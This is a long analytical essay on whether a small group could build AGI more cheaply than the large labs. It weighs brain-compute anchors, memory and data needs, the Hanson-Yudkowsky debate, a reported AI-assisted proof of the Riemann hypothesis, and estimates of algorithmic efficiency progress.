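The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP and multiplies it by about 1,000, assuming that engineers' first designs will be less efficient than the brain. The resulting 10^27 FLOP would cost $2 billion at late-2026 prices. Cotra gave this anchor 5% of the weight. The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the brain, so it adds up the activity of every nervous system over about a billion years. The total is about 10^41 FLOP, which would cost more than a billion years of the world's economic output. Cotra gave this anchor 10%. Most of the remaining weight went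 to estimates that assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size and extrapolate how much data such networks need.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes quotes and answers Cotra's reasons for doubting the lifetime anchor. One was that neural networks need far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, so training a network of the brain's size would take much more than 10^24 FLOP. Another was that several companies could already have paid for a run of 10^24 FLOP. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and nobody had produced a transformative AI with ten or even a thousand times that much computing.

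Byrnes replies by supposing that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that people could understand but haven't yet found, and that is very different from today's neural networks. Trends in how much data today's networks need then wouldn't apply to it, and companies haven't trained such a system because nobody has invented the algorithm. On these assumptions, Byrnes thinks it plausible, meaning a probability above 25%, that training would cost less than $10 million. Byrnes doesn't fully accept the assumptions or try to establish them in the reply, so this is more an answer to Cotra's objections than a reason to expect cheap AGI.

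They also disagree about the factor of 1,000. Cotra based it partly on other technologies, since manufactured things typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. Byrnes calls this double counting, because Carlsmith's figure already counts computer operations (FLOP). He expects the true factor to be well below 1, since a direct implementation wouldn't need to simulate individual neurons. For example, some brain circuits use a few dozen neurons to pass a wave of activity around a loop, and a program can produce the same output with one line of code that computes a sine.

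For hardware, Byrnes seems right about the double counting. But Cotra's factor also covers learning algorithms that are worse than the brain's, and Byrnes's low figure is for a method that many people have spent some years improving. A small group that got there first would be running the earliest and least efficient version, so Cotra's factor is the safer one for its budget, and the group could not pay for a $2 billion run.

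### What evolution contributed

A child's brain already has a lot built in at birth, so counting only the computation it has done since then may leave out most of the computation behind its abilities. Evolution adjusted how the brain is wired and what it finds rewarding over hundreds of millions of years. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn much.

The usual answer is that evolution could pass on very little information through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes, and it has to describe the whole body. It is too small to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience, and the genome supplies something closer to a learning program and its settings. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out those settings by trial and error.

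The program could be hard to find even though it is short. A 128-bit encryption key fits on one line, but guessing it could take 2^128 attempts. Researchers do have advantages over evolution, which relied on random changes and the number of surviving offspring. They can reason about why a design failed, measure an improvement in an afternoon, and study the brain itself. The evolution anchor is therefore best read as a very high upper limit on the computing needed for the search. A small group would still have to pay for research, because the $2 million doesn't include any of the experiments needed to find the right program.

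### Memory, and the brain's own hardware

If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses needs one byte, a copy of the brain would take 100 terabytes. Storing it would require more than 4,000 RTX 4090s, with 24 gigabytes each, or 1,250 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory ten times higher, at about 10^15 bytes. Memory does limit large simulations, and Zanichelli and colleagues name it and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a team in China simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics chips with 224 terabytes of memory. The neurons were highly simplified, and nobody has shown that such a simulation can think.

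Byrnes answers that a synapse is not a unit of knowledge. For example, the part of the brain that handles early vision has to learn to detect edges separately for every patch of the visual field, whereas a program can learn this once and reuse it everywhere. Byrnes estimates that an adult has stored no more than about 10 gigabytes of real information, which is roughly the total from storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, a rate Byrnes finds rather high. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed to people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost by heart. That much would fit in the memory of two H100s, which hold 160 gigabytes together, but not in the memory of one gaming card.

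Byrnes accepted a second correction, that a learner seems to need much more memory than its finished knowledge takes up. This matters more than the first to anyone training from scratch. The extra memory may be needed because the learner has to keep track of many possible explanations until it has enough evidence to tell which are right. Developers similarly find that training a large neural network and then compressing it works better than training a small one. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, told Byrnes that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, because of the memory required rather than the arithmetic.

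If Cannell is right and Byrnes is wrong, a group would have to rent around 1,250 H100s, and the chips' memory speed would limit how fast they could run a brain. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so together they would read 4.2 × 10^15 bytes per second. With 10^14 synaptic events per second and one byte per event, they could run a brain at up to about 42 times real-time speed. Thirty years of experience would take nine months and cost about $25 million. The memory objection, if sound, would rule out a hobbyist with a gaming PC but raise the small group's cost only about twelvefold.

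A related objection is that the brain's method may be efficient only on the brain's own hardware. Each synapse both stores a value and computes with it, so the brain doesn't have to move stored values to a separate processor. A graphics chip does, and it can do around 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that such chips reach their advertised speed only when multiplying dense matrices, while in the brain few neurons are active at any moment. An RTX 4090 fetches about 10^12 bytes per second. If every synaptic event needs its own byte, the card can handle only a hundredth of Byrnes's 10^14 events per second, even though its arithmetic is fast enough.

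But silicon also has advantages over the brain. Byrnes estimates that it switches about ten million times as fast as neurons, and he regards the cerebellum, which contains about half the brain's neurons, as mostly a workaround for slow nerve signals. Because most connections in the brain are short, he calculates that if 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain tissue 13.5 millimetres across, the traffic between chips would be only about a thousandth of the total. Until the brain's method is known, nobody can tell whether it can be rewritten so that each byte fetched from memory is used in many calculations.

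### Words heard and tokens read

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 12, according to an estimate from BabyLM, an annual contest in training language models on little text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

The comparison somewhat overstates children's advantage. Llama can answer more questions about law and chemistry than any 12-year-old, and in more languages. Children also learn from what they see and touch. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that at least 10^14 bytes reach the brain through the optic nerves in the first four years of life, which is more data than the text used to train a large model. But children blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so vision can't account for most of the gap.

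BabyLM entrants get either 100 million or 10 million words, and the organisers test their models on grammar, simple reasoning and language understanding. In the first contest in 2023, the winning models beat some that had trained on trillions of words. The winners had changed the network's design and trained on the same text many times. Attempts to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first mostly failed. In 2024, the winning model learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers also noticed that year that scores rose strongly with training compute, even though every entrant in a track had the same amount of text. In 2025 they limited the number of passes through the data.

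Other researchers have measured how much data additional computing can replace. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on computing. They combined several large models and used much stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and reached a loss that their standard method would need about 5 times as much data to match. In early 2026 the company Q Labs started NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, also with no limit on computing. Within weeks the entrants matched what a standard method achieves with ten times as much text.

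A tenfold gain is large for a few weeks' work but small compared with a 100,000-fold gap. These contests also measure loss or fairly basic language skills, so they show little about how much data a model would need to learn a profession.

If a brain performs 10^24 FLOP while hearing 10^8 words, it does 10^16 FLOP per word. Meta used about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per word to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, some 3,000 times less. Much of the brain's processing is for seeing and moving, but the amount it does per word may still partly explain why people can learn from so few words. For a small group, text is almost free and computing is expensive, so learning from less data would help only if it also reduced the total computation, or if the group wanted to teach skills for which little data exists.

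### How many factors of ten are left

Some people expect that AGI could eventually need far less computing than the brain. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, as saying that human ingenuity might fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995 after a hundred to a thousand years of work. Such a machine did roughly 10^8 operations per second, one ten-millionth of Carlsmith's central figure. Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim.

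Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a mind designed for science might need much less computing than a human brain, because evolution never selected people for doing science. It never selected them for chess either. Chess once seemed to need a person's full intelligence, but a program can beat any human using much less computation than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this comparison and found it reasonable, since a strong chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks the brain is better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows by how much.

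The most detailed published estimate comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its 2025 report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that once AI can replace all the human researchers at an AI company, AI systems could improve their own algorithms by 6 to 16 factors of ten on a fixed amount of computing.

The estimate puts the best possible learning algorithm at 4 to 10 factors of ten more efficient than the brain, so the other 2 to 6 must come from bringing the first such AI systems up to the brain's efficiency. If a company trains those systems with 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and a brain needs 10^24, the gap is 2 to 6 factors of ten. The doubts about Carlsmith's figure apply here too. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP per second, this gap shrinks by two factors of ten.

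For the range above the brain, the report lists ways an ideal learner could improve on a person and estimates the gain from each. People live too briefly to make full use of a brain their size, and if the scaling laws of language models applied to the brain, the best length of training could be millions of years. Only a small share of what a person experiences is relevant to any given job. Some people learn much faster than others with nearly the same brain. Better teaching material might give a gain of 3 to 300 times, and "fundamental improvements" to the brain's algorithm another 3 to 30. Multiplied together, the low estimates give 4 factors of ten. The report originally put the total for the high estimates at 12 factors of ten, then lowered it to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. A reader later recalculated the high total as 14. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report, agreed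 but kept 10 for the main results.

That correction did little harm, because the inputs were already so uncertain. Davidson got most of them by asking knowledgeable people to guess. One critic found no argument in the report that ruled out a gain of three thousand or even three million times from better data. Davidson conceded that the figure for fundamental improvements is "especially ungrounded" and that the range should probably be wider. When Davidson raised the upper limit from 10 factors of ten to 16, the chance of more than ten years' progress within one year rose from around 15% to about 25%.

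History doesn't settle the upper limit either. The report notes that the largest well-measured gain in training efficiency is about 100-fold, for matching the performance of GPT-2, a model from 2019. But that gain is in reaching an old level of performance with less computing. The report's estimate concerns getting much better performance from the same computing, which researchers have rarely measured. The cost of a transistor fell by far more, about 100-million-fold between 1969 and 2005, though that progress began far from any physical limit. Davidson has also estimated that physics allows about a million times more FLOP per joule than the brain achieves. That estimate covers energy, which *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, treats as a separate kind of efficiency from speed and the amount of data needed.

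Even the low end of Forethought's range would allow the thousandfold gain that a small group would need to beat a large lab. But the range is an estimate of what very large numbers of AI systems doing research, and thinking many times faster than people, might find before running out of improvements. If those systems belonged to a large lab, the lab would have the new methods first.

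## Is there one missing insight that a few people could find?

A small group has the best chance of reaching AGI first if only one idea is missing. Nobody needs a data centre to have an idea, and five researchers who happen to be looking in the right place may be at least as likely to find it as a thousand others. If AGI takes thousands of improvements, the organisation with the most staff and computing power will probably find them first.

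### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

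The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on this for years, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson doubts that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

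Yudkowsky offered the human brain as a counterexample. It changed fairly little in the few million years after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans took over the planet. He inferred that a few deep insights into intelligence could be worth more than a large stock of knowledge. In a 2011 debate, he still expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Hanson preferred the approach of Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984.

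Language models partly support both views. The program that trains one is short, and the same method works for law, chemistry and computer code, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But the model's knowledge comes from trillions of tokens of human writing, and its developers have spent years making small improvements, which fits Hanson's.

Hanson also listed conditions that make the best competitor in a field much better than the second best. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when competitors can find out about one another's work. A small group therefore needs AGI to depend on a few crucial choices and needs to keep its own choices secret.

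### Byrnes's case for a simple core

Steven Byrnes made the fullest recent case for Yudkowsky's side in June 2025. He expects language models never to reach AGI, by which he means an AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He thinks a different method will reach AGI and, soon afterwards, superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

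The argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a single learning algorithm that is much the same everywhere, starts out random, and accounts for most of human intelligence. Some experiments fit this view. In 2000 a team at MIT reported rerouting signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals learned to see with it, though poorly. Nobody knows what the algorithm is. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what each layer does.

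Byrnes thinks the algorithm must be simple because it fits in the genome, along with the design of the rest of the body. He adds that very little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Roughly half of those changes arose in the human lineage, and most have no effect. Yet people with this one brain design invented science and built rockets, which evolution never prepared them to do.

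The genome leaves room for a more complex learning algorithm than the word "simple" suggests. If 1% of its 750 megabytes describes how the brain learns, that is 7.5 megabytes, about as much as a program of 200,000 lines. Such a program could express one deep idea or the thousands of small ones that Hanson had in mind. The comparison with chimpanzees is also ambiguous. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the few genetic changes may mostly have produced more of the same tissue. That would be more like the large labs' scaling up of existing designs than like a new idea.

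Byrnes guesses that training an AGI from scratch would take many months on about one consumer gaming card. He also guesses that it would use a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. That is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost $40,000 at the rental rate used so far and is a fiftieth of the usual estimate of lifetime compute. The two guesses don't quite match, because an RTX 4090 running at 40% of its top speed does about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year and would need ten years. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which would cost about $10,000.

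Another researcher, posting online in 2023, gave a similar minimum of $5,000 to $10,000 if algorithms improve very greatly, and $100,000 to $200,000 if they improve more moderately. He withheld the report behind these figures because he thought it was too clear a roadmap, so nobody can check them. Part of the saving he expected comes from starting a small network with knowledge taken from existing large ones, so a group that did this would be using a lab's work.

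Byrnes also guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By comparison, he reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast AI progress, as implying millions of person-years. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence.

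But those tens of thousands would be reproducing a method someone else had found. To be first, a group must also do the research that leads to the first impressive result, which Byrnes thinks is most of the work. He doesn't estimate that work in person-years, but he guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He expects it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their findings and code. If so, the labs will see the crucial papers too. Byrnes lists more neurons and higher speed among the ways to get from human-level to superhuman AI, and a lab with a thousand times the computing power could have more of both.

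### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano has long argued that when an invention would be very profitable, many people work towards it and improve it step by step, so sudden jumps are rare. If a far better way to build AI existed, someone would probably have found at least a good part of it by now.

Byrnes concedes that such jumps are rare but gives as examples a redesigned baseball bat that became popular in 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The bat and the suitcase show that people can overlook a simple idea when hardly anyone is looking for it, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better ways to train AI. The nuclear case is a closer match. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in 1938 with equipment that fitted on a table. To turn the discovery into a bomb, the United States needed a project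 that employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Byrnes would say that AGI needs no such project, because a system that can learn anything can do its own engineering.

This reply is in tension with his low estimate of the computing needed. The less computing AGI takes, the longer people have had enough to build it. Gaming cards like the one he has in mind have been on sale since 2022. If an experiment costs $10,000, thousands of university groups could have stumbled on the method. None has, which is stronger evidence against a $10,000 AGI than against one that costs $100 million to try.

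One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, so people who doubt language models have no particular reason to expect a replacement within ten years. A crude calculation gives an idea of the odds. AI research has gone on for about 70 years without finding the missing idea. If every year has the same unknown chance of success, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of finding it in the next m years at

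m / (70 + m + 1)

or about 12% for ten years and 26% for 25. But the number of researchers has grown enormously. If the next ten years contain as much work as all the years so far, and each unit of work has the same chance, the rule gives about 50%. That is probably too high, since most of the work now goes into language models.

Byrnes himself answers that a field can change quickly once something works. Deep learning was a minor field in 2012, and GPT-4 came only five years after the first large language models in 2018. Another reader added that experiments using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime have only recently become affordable.

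### Whether weaker versions would come first

Even if a much better method exists, its first versions would probably be poor. Someone would publish one that proved useful for something, and the labs would then improve it with far more people and computing power, well before it amounted to AGI. Several readers challenged Byrnes with this argument.

He replies that only language models become useful early. Because they imitate human writing, they are useful early on but then, he expects, stall near the limits of what people already know. He argues that a system that has to work things out for itself is of little use until it understands a great deal, and by then it needs only a little more work to surpass people. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In chess, it went from random moves to beating the best existing program within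 hours.

But AlphaZero's history fits the objection better than its training run does. Go programs had been improving steadily for a decade before AlphaZero. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. DeepMind then used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games. So weaker versions did come first, researchers noticed them, and a large lab took the decisive step.

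Byrnes also can't think of an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Computing power is an obvious candidate, and he can dismiss it only because he thinks a training run would need so little of it. If his estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand or so, this part of the argument fails as well.

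Many people believe that a long series of small algorithmic gains made language models more efficient by many factors of ten, and a new method might need such a series too. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes calls this history somewhat misleading. He argues that, to the extent that it is true, the gains came about because language models rely on huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like learner wouldn't need.

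### Rival designs and the complexity of the brain

Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Others have since developed quite different designs, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. One reader observed that these match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it, and inferred that all of them hit the same limit and that most gains come from scale. On this view, researchers have already found roughly the best way to learn, and the cortex may do much the same thing. The reader cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist turned AI researcher, who thinks machine learning research has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets.

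But developers train the rival designs on the same kind of text as the transformer, to predict the next token, and adjust their parameters by the same method. As another reader replied, the shared limit could come from any of these choices. Byrnes expects the new method to differ in these ways, and he notes that different designs can have different scaling curves, as the transformer and an older kind of network did in a 2020 comparison by OpenAI. The convergence is good evidence that a hobbyist won't get a thousandfold gain by rearranging the layers of a language model, but it is little evidence about methods outside that family.

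Other readers objected that the brain isn't simple. One found it incoherent to cite the brain as evidence for a core of intelligence simpler than a language model, because the brain is the messier of the two. Each of a language model's main ingredients can be described on a page, while the brain's peculiarities fill whole journals. Another reader thought that the cortex and the transformer do broadly similar things, and that language models mostly lack the structures beneath the cortex, which help to set a person's goals and direct attention. If so, AGI might be built by adding to the language models that the labs already have.

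Byrnes answers that once researchers understand roughly how the brain works things out, they can take the details from about 100,000 existing papers. Adding the details would then be quick, but this assumes that people can recognise the right outline without the details.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, to show that a long search can miss something simple. A $1 million prize had not produced a proof, but he wrote that the proof could still be simple, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to find. He also wasn't sure that companies would have found a proof by spending billions of dollars on it.

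Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the maintainers of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and of its mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on Metaculus were still predicting 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

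The final stage of the work took about six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, which starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November. But he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. By his account, Claude then went far beyond him. For example, for a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested repeating one step of the construction about √X times, which he thinks will astonish other mathematicians.

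Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing this took. The blog argues that large resources were central to the result, but without the figure nobody can say how much an outsider would have had to spend. In any case, Alpöge was a specialist who worked with a large lab's model and built on a rival lab's result from the month before.

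The proof he released runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and a written version came to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of about 76,000 lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. That is less than 0.5% of the original's length, and Jay (2026) estimates in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it corresponds to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

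Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest was groundwork that built the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes an argument with one hard step, an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. That step draws on several advanced branches of number theory. Attempts at a shorter account are unfinished. Rubinstein's 265-page guide relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright, and the short derivation in Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) leaves one necessary bound unproved.

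So Byrnes was right that decades of failure didn't mean there was nothing to find. His suggestion that the answer might be simple has less support so far. The proof has a central idea, but that idea works only with a large body of existing theory, much as Hanson said of tools. The proof could still get much shorter, given how much it shrank in five days.

The first person to complete the proof had a lab's AI. Mowshowitz notes that Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, has written a rival draft of more than 900 pages, but Masullo says it is far from ready. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better. If an insight about learning is missing, a lab's models may find it in the same way. It would be harder to recognise than a proof, though, because a computer can confirm a proof with certainty,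 while a new learning method may need a long training run before anyone can tell whether it is any good.

Byrnes's view of language models has held up less well. He expected them to remain ordinary aids to research, like a programming library or a search engine. In 2025 one of his readers, who uses a lot of mathematics at work, wrote that OpenAI's o3 model failed more than 95% of the time at proving anything non-trivial. A year and a half later, a language model did much of the work on the most famous open problem in mathematics. But a proof doesn't test Byrnes's main prediction, that language models will never run something like a billion-dollar company on their own. Williams suggests AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

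### Companies betting on a new method

Several prominent researchers have started companies on the premise that the large labs' approach lacks something fundamental.

| Company | Founded | Funding made public | Training compute it could rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $3 billion | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | about $1 billion | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Keen Technologies | 2022 | $20 million | 10^25 FLOP |
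| Ndea | 2025 | no figure given at launch | unknown |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues. The company had about ten employees when it raised its first billion dollars in September 2024, and about twenty the following spring. In November 2025 Sutskever said that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He is most troubled that models generalise much worse than people do. He said he had ideas about what was missing but would not discuss them in public. The company had not released a model by then.

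Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs because he thinks predicting text will not lead to human-level AI. He wants a system that learns from video and other sensory data and predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every pixel. The company raised funding in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told reporters not to expect a product within a few months.

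François Chollet, who created a well-known set of puzzles that tests how AI handles unfamiliar problems, founded Ndea with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. They combine neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. Chollet has said that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years because it led the labs to stop publishing and drew everyone into working on language models.

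Of the four, Keen Technologies is the closest to an ordinary small group. Its founder, John Carmack, is best known for programming the video game *Doom* and employs a handful of researchers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, began working with him in 2023. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that learned to play Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The physical setup exposed weaknesses that simulations hide, such as slow reactions, but DeepMind already had a program that learned Atari games in simulation by 2013.

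None of these companies has overtaken the large labs. If Byrnes's figures are right, they don't lack money, since even Keen's $20 million would pay for 500 training runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Their failure so far is only weak evidence against him, because he expects the search to take years and the method to look useless until shortly before it succeeds. But Sutskever and LeCun don't seem to share his view of the cost, since each has raised at least enough to rent the computing for the largest known training run.

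## How fast has efficiency improved, and where did the gains come from?

Because researchers keep publishing better methods, a small group with a fixed budget can wait until it can afford to reproduce an old result. Estimates of how much the required computing falls each year range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of about 60. The estimates differ mainly because researchers have measured different things, and the fastest rates depend partly on help from larger models.

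### Tracking the cheapest model

One way to measure progress is to choose a test score and track how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They started from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, training EfficientNet to the same accuracy took 44 times fewer operations, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold reduction in three years.

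Such figures depend on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the measured gain 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The choice of benchmark and score can matter more, changing the estimated pace of progress about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. An old method can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so newer methods seem to save little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard score.

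The count also starts only once some model has reached the score, so it leaves out whatever made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown think that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Their factor of 44 therefore measures how much easier it became to repeat AlexNet, and is little guide to what it took to build it first.

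### Fitting compute, date and performance together

The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They began with a scaling law that treats model size and data separately, and let the efficiency of each grow with time:

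L = E + A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y0)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y0)))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y0 a reference year. The rates a and b measure how fast models get better at using parameters and data. If b is 0.9, a model trained on a given amount of text does as well as one trained a year earlier on e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as much. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

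Their central estimates are about 0.06 for a and 0.9 for b, which gives an efficiency gain of 2.6 times a year. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, they concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this kind of rate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but that is an extrapolation, and their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000 times. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

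The equation assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate and that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. It also assumes that a year's progress cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a model of this kind misspecified, because progress has mostly favoured large runs. It compares the method to how economists estimate technological progress, which is to measure the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Anything the equation leaves out, such as better data, is therefore counted as improved efficiency.

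Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected to the assumption about labs because they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose a lab with very good methods can lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker rival has to spend heavily to keep up. The largest runs then tend to use the worst methods, so the fit underestimates how much extra data helps and therefore overestimates progress over time. If the richest labs also have the best methods, the error goes the other way. In simulations with true progress of 45% a year, moderate correlations in these two directions produced estimates of 93% and 16.5%, respectively.

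Whitfill suspects an overestimate because of the exponent β. Controlled experiments have put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got 0.04. They calculate b by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so the experimental value would make b nine times smaller. Models would then have become about 10% better at using data each year, rather than 2.5 times better. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the comparison depends on the choice of experiment. Ho and colleagues found that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, close to the 0.048 that OpenAI measured in 2020. They think their result differs from those of later experiments because most of the models in their own data fall in a range of sizes where the two curves look alike.

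Comparing two models also makes 10% a year hard to believe. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this and similar models, Epoch estimates that efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year. At 10% a year, efficiency would have improved by a factor of only 1.6 over those five years.

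*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) partly met Whitfill's objection by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer, using the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. Between early 2023 and late 2024, efficiency improved 7.5 times across all developers, or roughly 3.5 times a year, through gains they shared. But developers differed in efficiency by up to 61 times. Even among models from the same developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

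Because of this scatter, tracking only the model that used the least compute can overstate progress. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period studied. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. If models vary this much, the minimum compute for any score will fall as more models are counted, even if the typical method has hardly improved.

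### From 1.6 to 60 times a year

The fastest well-known estimate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen scores on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median slope and 57-fold a year at a weighted average, which the title rounds to 60.

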